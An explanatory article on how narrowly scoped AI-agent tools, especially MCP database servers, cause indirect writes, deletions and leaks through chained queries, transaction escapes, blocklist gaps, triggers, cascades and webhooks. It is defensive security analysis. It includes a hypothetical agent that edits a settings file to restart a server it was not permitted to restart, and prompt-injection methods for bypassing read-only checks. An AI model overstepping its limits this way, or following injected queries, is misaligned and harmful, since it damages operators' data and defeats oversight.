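# Indirect side effects of narrowly scoped tools for AI agents

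## Tools, permissions and what they cause

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are functions such as "run this query" or "post this message" that other software carries out for it. Developers often give an agent only a few narrow tools to limit the harm a mistake or an attack can do. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions might have one tool that reads an order database and another that replies to tickets, but none that deletes records or moves money.

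The restriction limits what the agent can call, but the effects of a call depend on the rest of the system. A database may run code of its own when a row changes, a chat program may fetch every link posted in it, and a second agent may read what the first one wrote. A side effect is a change or disclosure that a call causes besides the result it returns. In several public cases, narrow, permitted calls have had side effects that included writes, deletions and leaks of private data.

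### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and a value for each argument. A surrounding program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as models calling tools in a loop on behalf of a person. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize mentions of an event in recent emails and save the summary to a text file. To fulfill this one request, the agent searches the user's email, retrieves messages and writes to local storage.

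The tool interface is the set of tools an agent has and the arguments each accepts. Many developers now build it with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other programs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries when it announced the July 2026 version. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, explains that the client is the connector on the other side, inside the application the user talks to.

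The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, part of the current specification, describes how a model uses tools. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a name, a description and a schema of arguments for each. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server runs it and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. One of the specification's sample tools takes the name of a city and returns the weather. Another takes a region and a query in SQL, the standard database language, and runs the query on a Google database. Each is one tool with a one-line description, but the second accepts any SQL query, so the number of tools on a list is a poor guide to how much an agent can do with them.

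The exchange also doesn't show what the server does between the call and the result. The server may hold a password that the model never receives, and it may use an account with far broader permissions than a reader would expect from the tool's description.

### Least privilege

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses an email summarizer to show why developers narrow an agent's tools. The agent only has to summarize an email, so it doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete email. If those tools are available when the agent reads an attacker's message, the defense depends entirely on the model refusing to misuse them. Withholding the tools makes those calls impossible.

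The reasoning behind narrowly scoped tools is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for secure systems, including least privilege: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, so fewer programs need an audit when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the eight principles served best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

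The rule of least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can settle its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's task isn't known until the user asks for it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is done. For that task, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box, with no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges. By then it may have read text from strangers, so the system cannot safely let it set its own new limits. A developer who must choose the tools in advance will tend to include whatever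 a user might plausibly ask for.

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out a second difficulty themselves. Their paper dealt mostly with direct access to information rather than indirect access, as when a user asks a database system for the average of a set of numbers that the user supposedly cannot reach. They called this emphasis perhaps the chief defect of their approach, since they saw no conceptual reason to treat the two kinds of access differently.

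### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro (2003) distinguish permission from authority in *Paradigm Regained*. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly. Authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages and uses them to send him copies of the file. Bob now has authority to read the file, although nobody has changed his permissions. His authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as the arrangement of permissions, and he would lose it if she stopped sending copies.

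They found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and wrote that there is "an enormous difference between the two".

Suppose an agent's only tool lets it add rows to a table of support tickets, and that is its only permission. Another program watches the table and emails the text of each new ticket to the address in it. The agent then has authority to send email to anyone, even though it has no email tool. A reviewer who checks the agent's list of tools will find it correct and suitably short. Without the mailing program, the same tool would be harmless.

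A tool list limits an agent's permissions, but the harm the agent can cause depends on its authority. To bound that authority, a developer has to know which other programs respond to the agent's calls and what those programs do. Miller and Shapiro note that the arrangement of permissions alone still gives a conservative bound. If no chain of permitted interactions leads from the agent to the customer database, the agent cannot affect that database by any overt route. If a chain exists, the agent might be able to affect it, and someone has to examine the behavior of each program along the chain to find out.

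Much ordinary software creates such chains. A trigger is code that a database runs automatically when a row is added, changed or deleted. A webhook is a web request that one service automatically sends to another when an event occurs. A cache stores earlier results for reuse, so a program that can write to it may influence every program that reads from it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, applies to caches. The two researchers warned that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between those users.

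An allowlist, a list of the only commands, tables or web addresses that a program may use, is a common way to enforce least privilege. But if an allowed table has a trigger, writing to that table still sets off the trigger.

### Attackers, errors and goals

A harmful tool call can result from an attacker's text, the agent's own error, or the agent's pursuit of a goal that someone legitimately gave it.

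Attackers usually use prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. In a post on tool safety, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an attacker has put in a web page, an email or a calendar event. They cite a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The safety of a tool that searches emails therefore depends on what it is combined with. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and the maintainers conclude that the risk is a property of the whole session.

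Christodorescu and colleagues explain that trying to solve the problem by training agents to ignore any instruction that does not come from the user, or by filtering such instructions out, would break useful behavior. An agent learns how to use a tool from its documentation, which also comes from outside. An agent asked to summarize an issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly summarize both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably determine where an instruction came from.

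Security researchers often describe a manipulated agent as a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes events at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could also write to the company's own directory, because it kept usage records there, and that directory held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and nothing in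 the request showed which it was using.

The Tymshare compiler involved no language model and no hidden instruction. The user supplied a file name where the program expected one, so a filter for suspicious text would have found nothing. Removing the rights the compiler did not need would not have been enough either, because it had to write both its own records and its users' output. Limiting its own right to the records alone would have protected the bills, but a user could still have used the same trick on the records.

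Miller and Shapiro illustrate a solution with two Unix commands that can each copy a file. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it must run with the right to open any file its user might name. The command "cat", when the user redirects its input and output, receives two files that are already open and needs no other access. If Tymshare's users had passed the compiler an open file in the same way, they could not have passed it the billing file, because they had no right to open it. Most agent tools resemble "cp", because the model supplies a name, an address or a query and the server uses its own access to act on it. Iyer and Babu even call agents confused deputies "by construction".

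An agent can misuse its tools without being attacked. Iyer and Babu note that a hallucinated plan or a single misstep can lead an agent to invoke any tool it can see, just as an injected instruction can. For example, an agent may confuse a test database with the live one even when every message it has read is genuine.

Goal pursuit differs from both prompt injection and mistakes. The agent may understand its tools and task perfectly well, and use a permitted call to reach a result that the developer meant to rule out, because that result helps finish the job. For example, an agent without permission to restart a server might discover that the server restarts whenever a certain settings file changes, and that it is allowed to edit the file. Better detection of malicious text would help with prompt injection but not with mistakes or goal pursuit. Giving the agent less authority limits the damage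 in all three cases.

### What "read-only" means

Even a "read-only" label usually describes only what a request is for, not what the receiving system will do in response.

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, has long had a label of this sort. Its standard defines GET, the request a browser sends when someone follows a link, as a "safe" method. This means that the request is essentially read-only in purpose and is not intended to change anything on the server. The standard still allows side effects. Most servers log each request, and a programmer can make a server do anything in response to a GET.

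In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. The HTTP standard classes following a link as a safe request, meant only to read data, but some web applications had built their "delete" buttons as ordinary links. The accelerator followed these along with all the others, using the logged-in user's access, and so deleted users' data even though no attacker was involved.

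The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has similar labels, called hints. According to its schema, a tool whose read-only hint is true "does not modify its environment". The destructive hint matters only for tools that are not read-only. If it is true, the tool may make destructive changes, and if it is false, the tool only adds things. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can change its environment and may destroy something. MCP's maintainers report that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

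The July 2026 specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page lists no changes to the hints. When developers first proposed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". As a compromise, the specification lets each client use the information it has about the server to decide how much weight to give a hint.

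The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A client may skip confirmation for a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only, in which case nobody reviews the call before it runs. The protocol's maintainers warn that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files.

Even a trusted server can give a wrong hint, because its developer knows the server's code but may know little about the database or service that a customer will connect to it. For example, a developer can fairly mark a tool that inserts a row into a table as non-destructive, since it only adds data. If the customer's database has a trigger that deletes older rows on each insertion, every call to the tool destroys data, even though the tool is still marked non-destructive. When someone needs a guarantee, such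 as that a tool cannot send data out, the maintainers advise using network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

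## Read-only database servers that allowed writes

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) read-only hint describes a tool but doesn't prevent it from writing. Some MCP servers also try to block writes themselves. Anthropic, the AI company that created the protocol, published one as a reference implementation (sample code for developers to study and adapt). It connected agents to PostgreSQL (or Postgres), an open-source database, where they could list the tables, look up their structure and run queries. A company could, for instance, let an agent answer questions about customers' transactions without worrying that it would change them.

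In August 2025, researchers at the software monitoring company Datadog published a way around the read-only restriction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that a single call to the query tool could delete every table in the database.

### How a query escaped its transaction

A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all. A program either commits a transaction, which makes its changes permanent, or rolls it back, which discards them. PostgreSQL offers read-only transactions, in which it rejects commands that would change ordinary tables.

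For every call, Anthropic's server took a database connection, started a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query, rolled the transaction back and returned the rows. If an agent sent a command to delete all the tables, PostgreSQL rejected it.

The library that connected the server to PostgreSQL accepted several commands in one string and ran them in order, so the first command could end the read-only transaction and the rest would run without that limit. The researchers needed only two commands, one to commit the transaction and one to delete the tables. When the server tried to roll back afterwards, the database was already empty, and PostgreSQL returned a warning that no transaction was in progress.

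Datadog Security Labs classifies the flaw as SQL injection, in which text from a user changes the structure of the SQL that a program runs. Usually, a developer writes a query with a gap for a value such as a customer's name, and an attacker fills the gap with SQL. Anthropic's tool was instead designed to run any query an agent wrote. The only fixed structure was the transaction around the query, and the query could end that transaction.

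An attacker didn't need an account on the database. The researchers imagine a chatbot that uses the server to look things up for the public. A user tells the chatbot that the company is preparing a migration and asks it to run a query exactly as written. If the chatbot complies, the server deletes the tables using its own access, which the user never had. This makes the server a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. An agent might also escape the transaction by accident, for example by sending a script that contains a commit, though the researchers give no example.

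### The repair and its slow spread

Datadog's patch made two changes. The first was to run each query as a PostgreSQL prepared statement, which can contain only one command. An agent can still send a command that ends the transaction, but it can't add a second command to run afterwards. The second change was to close the database connection after every call, so that the next call starts with a fresh one.

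The patch is a few lines long, but it took a long time to reach users. Anthropic released the server with the flaw on November 19, 2024. Eight days later, a security researcher reported the problem through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing vulnerabilities. Datadog didn't know about that report and sent its own, with the patch attached, on April 1, 2025. On April 9 it sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server and released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic fixed the code in its public repository on May 29, six months after the first report. That day it also archived the server, along with others it considered unready for production.

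Anthropic did not publish the corrected code on npm, the main distribution site for JavaScript packages, or on Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run copies of software, so anyone who installed the server from either site still got the flawed version. Anthropic marked the server as deprecated on July 10, but when Datadog Security Labs published its account in August, the server was still being downloaded 21,000 times a week from npm and 1,000 times a week from Docker Hub. In an undated project description on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the developers of a competing Postgres server reported about 20,000 weekly npm downloads and wrote that the npm package had never received a patch. They have an interest in saying so, but their number is close to Datadog's. Download counts include automatic and repeated installations, so neither figure shows how many live databases were exposed.

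Copies are another obstacle, because fixing the original doesn't fix them. The security company Trend Micro found a different SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a smaller database system. Anthropic had clearly stated that the code was not for production use, and it also archived this server on May 29, 2025. By then developers had forked or copied the repository more than 5,000 times.

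### Settings that later queries inherit

Datadog Security Labs recommends connecting an MCP server through a database role with restricted rights, whether or not the server has the patch. If the role lacks permission to delete tables, PostgreSQL rejects the command both inside and outside a transaction. But the lab called this only a partial solution because of how the server reused its connections.

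Opening a database connection takes time, so many programs keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for successive requests. Each connection has its own session, with settings such as the time zone or the longest time a query may run. According to PostgreSQL's manual page for *SET*, only superusers, the accounts exempt from nearly all permission checks, and users who have been specifically granted permission can change some settings. Ordinary users can change many of the others for their own session.

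A role that may only read tables can still change its session's settings. PostgreSQL normally undoes such a change if the program rolls back the transaction in which it was made. Anthropic's server rolled back after every call, which would have undone a change made inside the transaction. But an agent could end the transaction first and then change the setting, and the rollback would not undo it.

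The researchers used this to set a one-millisecond limit on queries. Any later query on the same connection that took longer failed, even if it came from another user. By default, the pool discarded a connection after ten idle seconds, so a busy server could keep the bad setting longer than a quiet one.

The attack caused an outage but left the data intact, so it is much less serious than deleting the tables. It matters because table permissions could not have prevented it. Everyone who used the chatbot reached the database through the same role, and sometimes through the same connection, so PostgreSQL could not tell them apart. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms fits this case well because users did not know they were sharing a connection. Closing the connection after each call removes the path between users, but every call must then open a new connection.

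### Checks on the text of a query

In an ordinary application, developers write the SQL queries in advance and let users supply only certain values, such as an order number. Datadog Security Labs observes that agents often need more open-ended tools. Developers who accept free-form SQL need another way to keep it harmless, and many inspect the text of the query before running it.

A server from the company ExecuteAutomation had a tool for reading data that accepted any query beginning with "select", the SQL command for retrieving rows, and rejected everything else. The security researcher Liran Tal reported that this check was not enough, and the flaw became CVE-2025-59333 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), the record in the OSV vulnerability database, describes two weaknesses. The first is that the text could begin with a harmless read and continue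 with other commands, the same weakness Datadog found in Anthropic's server.

The second weakness remains even if the server accepts only one command. A "select" query can call functions, and functions can do more than return data. Some databases contain functions that their developers wrote to update tables. PostgreSQL also has built-in functions for administrators, and Tal used one in his demonstration. He started a deliberately slow query, used the read-only tool to find it in the database's list of current activity, and then called a function that terminated it. Both of the tool's queries began with "select", and neither changed a table. The list also showed the text of other people's queries, which may contain private data.

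OSV rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. Its record covers every version up to 1.1.0 and lists no fixed version. Tal's advice to the developers included rejecting chained commands, limiting the tool to particular tables, and requiring users to set fine-grained permissions in the database itself.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used a blocklist in its own Postgres server, which searched each query for forbidden constructs. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (September 4, 2026) reported that the list was incomplete. An attacker with no account could modify data despite the read-only limit by writing SQL into content that a legitimate user later submitted while working with the server. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, an independent write-up, identifies one of the missing items as a function that changes session settings and can be called inside an ordinary "select" query. Version 1.1.7 had repaired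 the list on June 25, about ten weeks before the bulletin.

Five days later, AWS published a second bulletin, *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), about the same check. PostgreSQL has a command that exports data by passing it to another program on the machine where the database runs. The export changes no table, but whoever writes the command chooses which program runs. Before version 1.1.7, AWS's server allowed this command in its default read-only mode, so a tool meant for reading tables could run operating system commands on that machine.

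The second flaw affected only customers who ran their own PostgreSQL server and connected the agent through a superuser role or a role granted the right to run programs on the host. With any other role, PostgreSQL would have refused the export even though AWS's check had missed it.

A blocklist has to include every harmful construct in the language, but PostgreSQL lets users add functions and extensions, so no list can be complete for every database. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite approach in another of their eight principles, fail-safe defaults, which is to decide what a program may do and refuse everything else.

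Developers elsewhere made similar mistakes. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a read-only tool in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases. The tool checked each query against a weak blocklist, then ran it over a connection that accepted several commands at once, so a write could follow a harmless read. Akamai, an internet security company, found that a server for the Apache Doris database validated only the first part of a query. Tal's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server*, published by Node.js Security, describes the same multiple-command fault in a server from the database company Xata. Xata's maintainers removed the code.

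Other checks failed because they interpreted a query differently than the database did. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) concerns the company's server for MySQL, another common database. Comments in SQL are normally notes for human readers, but someone could get a statement past the read-only check by placing comments inside it. AWS's server for DocumentDB, a database that doesn't use SQL, had a related problem. A query there can be a pipeline of processing stages, some of which write their results back to the database. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026), the server's read-only mode did not block those stages.

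Researchers publish the checks they manage to break, so these cases can't show what share of MCP servers have such flaws. The AWS bulletins, Datadog's account and OSV's record of Tal's report don't mention an attack on a real deployment. The cases do show that the same few errors occurred in unrelated projects, including those of a large cloud company with its own security team.

### An allowlist inside a read-only transaction

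Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, had a more careful design. In its restricted mode, it parsed each query into its grammatical parts and accepted only approved kinds of parts. It also had an allowlist of functions, which avoids the main weakness of a blocklist because a function that nobody thought about is forbidden by default. Queries that passed these checks ran in a read-only transaction.

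VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with discovering a gap in how the server applied the allowlist. A query can call a function to calculate a value or use one as the source of its rows, where it would normally name a table. The server checked function names against the allowlist only in the first case. PostgreSQL has functions that read files on its host machine. The server blocked such a function when a query used it to calculate a value, but ran it when a query used it as a source of rows, and returned the file's contents to the agent. Files on a database host can contain passwords and encryption keys.

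Restricted mode still blocked Chen's attempt to create a table. But reading a file changes nothing in the database, so the read-only transaction did not block it. Chen had connected as PostgreSQL's default superuser, which can read files on the host. A role without that permission would have received an error.

OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) covers every version up to 0.3.0 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, a score that reflects what an attacker could obtain and gives little indication of whether anyone is trying. According to Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (2026), Chen reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and a proposed fix was still awaiting review in early September. On December 2, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version, along with no known exploitation and an estimated 0.3% chance of any in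 the following 30 days.

### Why the database role is the stronger limit

The PostgreSQL manual page *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that a read-only transaction forbids, including those that create, alter or delete tables and those that change permissions. It describes this as a "high-level notion of read-only" under which some writes to disk can still happen.

PostgreSQL users had discussed the difference between read-only transactions and real access control long before anyone connected an agent to a database. In the mailing-list thread *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY;* (2006), Fuhr described a role with the same rights as a full account, except that its transactions were read-only by default. He pointed out that the role could switch off the default and then do anything the full account could. Granting the role only the rights it needed would be more secure, but somebody would have to remember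 to set them on every object the role might use. Fuhr thought read-only transactions were convenient for preventing "oops" mistakes.

His distinction applies to agents. A read-only transaction will stop an agent that sends a delete command because it has confused two databases. It is much weaker against text an attacker has written to get around it, or against an agent that works out how to end the transaction because its task requires a write.

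The table compares the three places where a developer can enforce "read-only". It assumes a text check like ExecuteAutomation's, a library that accepts several commands in one call, and a role that may only read certain tables.

| What the call attempts | Check that the text begins with "select" | Read-only transaction | Restricted role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a table with a single command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
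| Read a row, end the transaction, then delete a table | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Read a file on the database's host through a function | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Change a session setting through a function | Allowed | Allowed, then undone by the rollback | Allowed for many settings |
| Return private rows from a permitted table | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The role works better because PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions whenever a command runs, regardless of how the command is worded or what came before it in the same text. The MCP server's developer also doesn't need to know all the SQL that the database accepts. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the text check and the transaction are meant to control how the server uses its permissions, while the role reduces the permissions themselves.

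AWS reached the same conclusion about its own products. Its MySQL bulletin describes the server's read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the configured database user's permissions as the effective boundary. Both Postgres bulletins call a dedicated role with minimal rights the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

AWS recommends allowing an agent that only reads data to connect and read the schemas (named groups of tables) it needs, and nothing else. An agent that has to write should get only specific insert, update or delete rights on specific tables. AWS warns against connecting through a superuser or the main administrative account. These accounts can bypass row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. They can also read stored credentials and end other users' sessions, so they are dangerous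 even if the agent never changes a table.

AWS also suggests making read-only transactions the default for the role, as in the arrangement Fuhr described. This has the same weakness. According to postgresqlco.nf's reference page on *default_transaction_read_only*, it is "not really a security setting", since anyone can turn it off in their own session. The default still helps prevent mistakes, but the customer has to rely on the grants to stop an attacker.

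AWS reasonably keeps the blocklist as an additional layer. A text check can reject an obviously wrong query early, and it can cover some things that table permissions don't, such as changes to session settings. The prepared statement and the fresh connection in Datadog's patch are useful for the same reason, but none of these measures is a substitute for the role.

Even with a restricted role, the agent can read every row that the role can, and an attacker may persuade it to pass those rows on. Some database functions and triggers run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, so a role without write access can sometimes cause a write through them. A customer who wants a firm limit has to check which functions and triggers the role can set off, as well as what it can access directly.

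The developer of an MCP server can't create the read-only role, because customers choose the database account when they install the server. The developer can only recommend a minimal role, or prevent the server from starting when the account has too many rights. Callahan writes that Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode was appealing because it seemed to make agents' access safe without a separate read-only role. Customers who relied on restricted mode and connected through a superuser account had no other safeguard when it failed.

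## Triggers, cascades and webhooks inside the database

A restricted role limits the commands an agent can send to a database, but the database may respond to a permitted command by changing other tables or contacting another service. Developers routinely set up PostgreSQL to do this to keep logs complete, remove records that no longer belong to anything, or tell other programs about a change. An agent with permission to change one row can set off several of these responses at once.

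### From one statement to several

A PostgreSQL trigger calls a function when a table changes. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* explains that the function can run before or after the change, and once per row or once per statement. If it runs before the change, it can alter the new row or cancel the operation for that row. Functions that run afterwards usually copy the change to other tables or check it against them.

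PostgreSQL's *Trigger Functions* gives typical examples. One trigger rejects negative salaries and records who changed each employee's row and when. Another keeps a table of sales totals up to date. In the sample data, two sales worth 10 and 20 fall in the same period, so the total is 30, and deleting the first sale reduces it to 20. An agent that deletes the sale also changes a figure that managers may rely on, even though the totals table doesn't appear in its command.

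The triggers that run don't always match what the command appears to do. A per-statement trigger runs even if the statement affects no rows. Developers may also split a large table into partitions, such as one for each year. When an update moves a row to another partition, PostgreSQL deletes the row from the old partition and inserts it into the new one, which runs the per-row delete triggers. Someone reviewing an agent that is only allowed to update rows could easily overlook the delete triggers.

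A trigger's commands can fire further triggers. PostgreSQL sets no direct limit on the length of the chain, so the programmer has to prevent endless loops. Informix, another database system, stops a chain at 61 triggers, according to HCL Software's *Cascading Triggers*.

Foreign keys can also spread a change. A foreign key is a rule that a value in one table must match a row in another. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* gives the example of a shop database with tables for products, orders and order items, where each item links one order to one product. In this example, PostgreSQL blocks the deletion of any product that still appears in an order, but if someone deletes an order, it deletes the order's items too. This automatic deletion is called a cascade.

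Cascades happen only if a developer sets them up. By default, deleting a row that other rows refer to usually produces an error. The manual suggests cascades for things that cannot exist on their own, such as the items in an order. In another of its examples, deleting a tenant (one of the customer organizations that share a service) also deletes all of that tenant's users and posts.

Checking one foreign key at a time can be misleading. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, gives an example with three generations of a family in its guide *cascade deletes*. The foreign key from child to father prevents the deletion of a grandparent. But if the child also has a cascading foreign key to a mother, the cascade takes precedence, according to the guide.

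### Whose rights each step uses

A trigger function normally runs with the rights of the role whose command set it off, but one marked "security definer" runs with its owner's rights. A good use of this setting is the example function in PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, which compares a password with the stored one and returns only true or false, so callers can check a password without permission to read the password table.

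Such a function can be a well-designed narrow tool for an agent, but it runs with all of its owner's permissions, and a list of the agent's table permissions won't show this. By default, every role can call a new function. The manual recommends revoking this permission and granting it to selected roles in the same transaction that creates the function, so that there is no moment when every role can call it.

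Cascades use different rights again, because PostgreSQL runs a cascade as the owner of the table that holds the dependent rows. Lane gave this answer from the source code in *Where is it documented what role executes constraint triggers?*, after the developer Chapman Flack asked on a PostgreSQL mailing list because he couldn't find it in the manual. Lane didn't know whether any documentation for users explained it. In another thread, *Delete cascade trigger runs security definer*, a developer added that anything a cascade triggers also runs as that owner. The related checks on foreign keys still switch roles in a similar way, as Langote (2026) noted in *Begin RI fast-path index scan under the switched user id* when changing the code that August.

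In the shop, a role that may delete orders can therefore indirectly delete order items without any permission on the items table. It may not even be able to see the items. PostgreSQL's row-level security can hide rows from particular roles, but its *Row Security Policies* explains that a table's owner is normally exempt.

### Counting the effects of one call

Suppose the shop gives an agent one tool, which deletes an order by its number. The tool's role can read and delete orders and add entries to the orders' change log. It has no rights on the order items or their change log. The tables follow the manual's cascade example, and both orders and items have the manual's audit trigger, which logs each change with the time and the current user. A customer asks the agent to cancel an order with three items, and the agent deletes it.

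| Step | Rows changed | Whose rights apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool deletes the order | 1 deleted | The tool's role |
| A trigger logs the deleted order | 1 added | The tool's role |
| The foreign key deletes the order's items | 3 deleted | The owner of the items table |
| A trigger logs the deleted items | 3 added | The owner of the items table |

The call changes eight rows in four tables, but the tool's command targets only one of those rows. PostgreSQL reports one deleted row to the tool because its count covers only the table in the command.

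The logs are misleading too. The manual's trigger records the current user, which for the three items is the table's owner, so an investigator who searches the logs for the agent's role will find one entry out of four. This applies from PostgreSQL 18, which runs a trigger as the role that was active when the change happened. Earlier versions used whichever role was active when the trigger ran, which could be different.

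The developer could mark the logging function as security definer. The tool's role would then need no permission to write to the log, so an agent with broader tools couldn't add false entries directly. But the entry for the order would also name the function's owner, unless the developer changed the function to record the account that logged in.

Even people who work with triggers can misjudge how they interact with cascades. In *Trigger firing order*, Baldwin described building an audit log meant to link each changed row to the statement that caused the change. When he tested it with cascading foreign keys, the results surprised him and partly broke his design.

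All of these changes belong to one transaction. If logging the deletion fails, PostgreSQL restores the order and its items, so the agent can't leave the deletion partly finished.

### Webhooks

A database webhook extends the chain of effects to other services. Supabase's documentation describes its version as a wrapper around triggers. The customer chooses a table, the kinds of change to watch for and a web address. After each matching change, the database sends that address a message with the table's name, the kind of change and the row's contents. For an update, it includes both the old and new rows.

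Because these webhooks are triggers, a cascade can set them off. If the shop's warehouse has a webhook for deleted order items, the agent's single call will send the warehouse three messages. The warehouse's software might then return the goods to stock or start a refund. Neither the agent's role nor the database's permissions control those actions.

Supabase's extension for web requests queues each request and sends it only after the transaction commits, so nothing is sent if the transaction fails. Restoring the deleted rows doesn't recall a request that has already been sent. The tool may return its result before the request is sent, and the result doesn't include the other service's response. An agent that checks its work by rereading the orders table will find the change it expected but no sign of the request.

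A webhook can also disclose data, since it forwards whatever an agent writes into the row. The address is usually fixed and belongs to the company or one of its suppliers, so an attacker who manipulates the agent can't choose where the data goes. The danger is greater if the receiving service passes the text on to someone else.

A tool's description is unlikely to mention any of this. As with the read-only hints, the developer of an MCP server can't know how each customer's database is set up. Even if a company writes its own tools, a colleague may add a webhook months later without knowing that an agent uses the table. The agent can't learn about the webhook from a list of tables and columns either, since databases record triggers separately. A warning in the description could help an agent avoid a mistake, but it wouldn't stop an attacker or an agent from causing the side effect on purpose.

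### Side effects of reading

An agent that only reads tables doesn't fire these triggers, but its queries can call functions. PostgreSQL divides functions into three classes. PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* says a "volatile" function "can do anything, including modifying the database". Functions are volatile unless their developer chooses another class. "Stable" and "immutable" functions are not supposed to modify the database, and they differ in how long their results stay the same for the same inputs.

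PostgreSQL uses these volatility classes to plan queries efficiently. It may skip repeated calls to a stable function, but it calls a volatile function again for every row where the query needs the value. If the volatile function has a side effect, one query over a thousand rows may cause that effect a thousand times.

The labels "stable" and "immutable" aren't reliable enough to determine which functions an agent can safely call. PostgreSQL rejects a stable function that contains a command to change data, but the version 18 manual, as copied in begriffs open source's *Function Volatility Categories*, warns that this test is not completely bulletproof, because a stable function can call a volatile one that makes the change. When a developer asked whether PostgreSQL could detect functions with side effects, Lane, in *function side effects*, replied that relying on the labels to protect a database's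 integrity would be "entirely unsafe".

A read-only transaction is more useful here because it restricts commands inside functions as well as those the agent writes, whoever owns the function. Within one, a security definer function can't change an ordinary PostgreSQL table, even if the function's owner has permission to. A restricted role can't guarantee this, so the two measures complement each other as long as the agent can't end the transaction.

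A read-only transaction in PostgreSQL can still have side effects. It can change temporary tables, which last no longer than the session. According to the manual's chapter on standby servers, an ordinary read-only transaction can also send notifications to other programs connected to the database. If one of those programs responds by updating a table, it does so in its own transaction, which may not be read-only.

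### Errors that reveal hidden rows

Even without a trigger or function, PostgreSQL can reveal information about rows that row-level security hides from the user. To keep data consistent, it must check unique values and foreign keys against every row, including the hidden ones. According to its documentation, these checks always bypass row-level security and can leak information through a covert channel, a path not meant for communication.

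Suppose an agent may see only the customers in its own region, but every customer in the database must have a different email address. If the agent tries to add a customer and gets an error about a duplicate address, it learns that a customer in another region already uses that address, even though it can't see that customer's record.

Deletions cause the same problem. The thread *How should row-security affects ON UPDATE RESTRICT / CASCADE ?* discusses a user who tries to delete a row that a hidden row refers to. If PostgreSQL blocks the deletion, the user learns that the hidden row exists. If it allows the deletion, the hidden row refers to something that no longer exists. One participant argued that consistent data is a more fundamental requirement than concealing the row, and PostgreSQL's checks preserve consistency.

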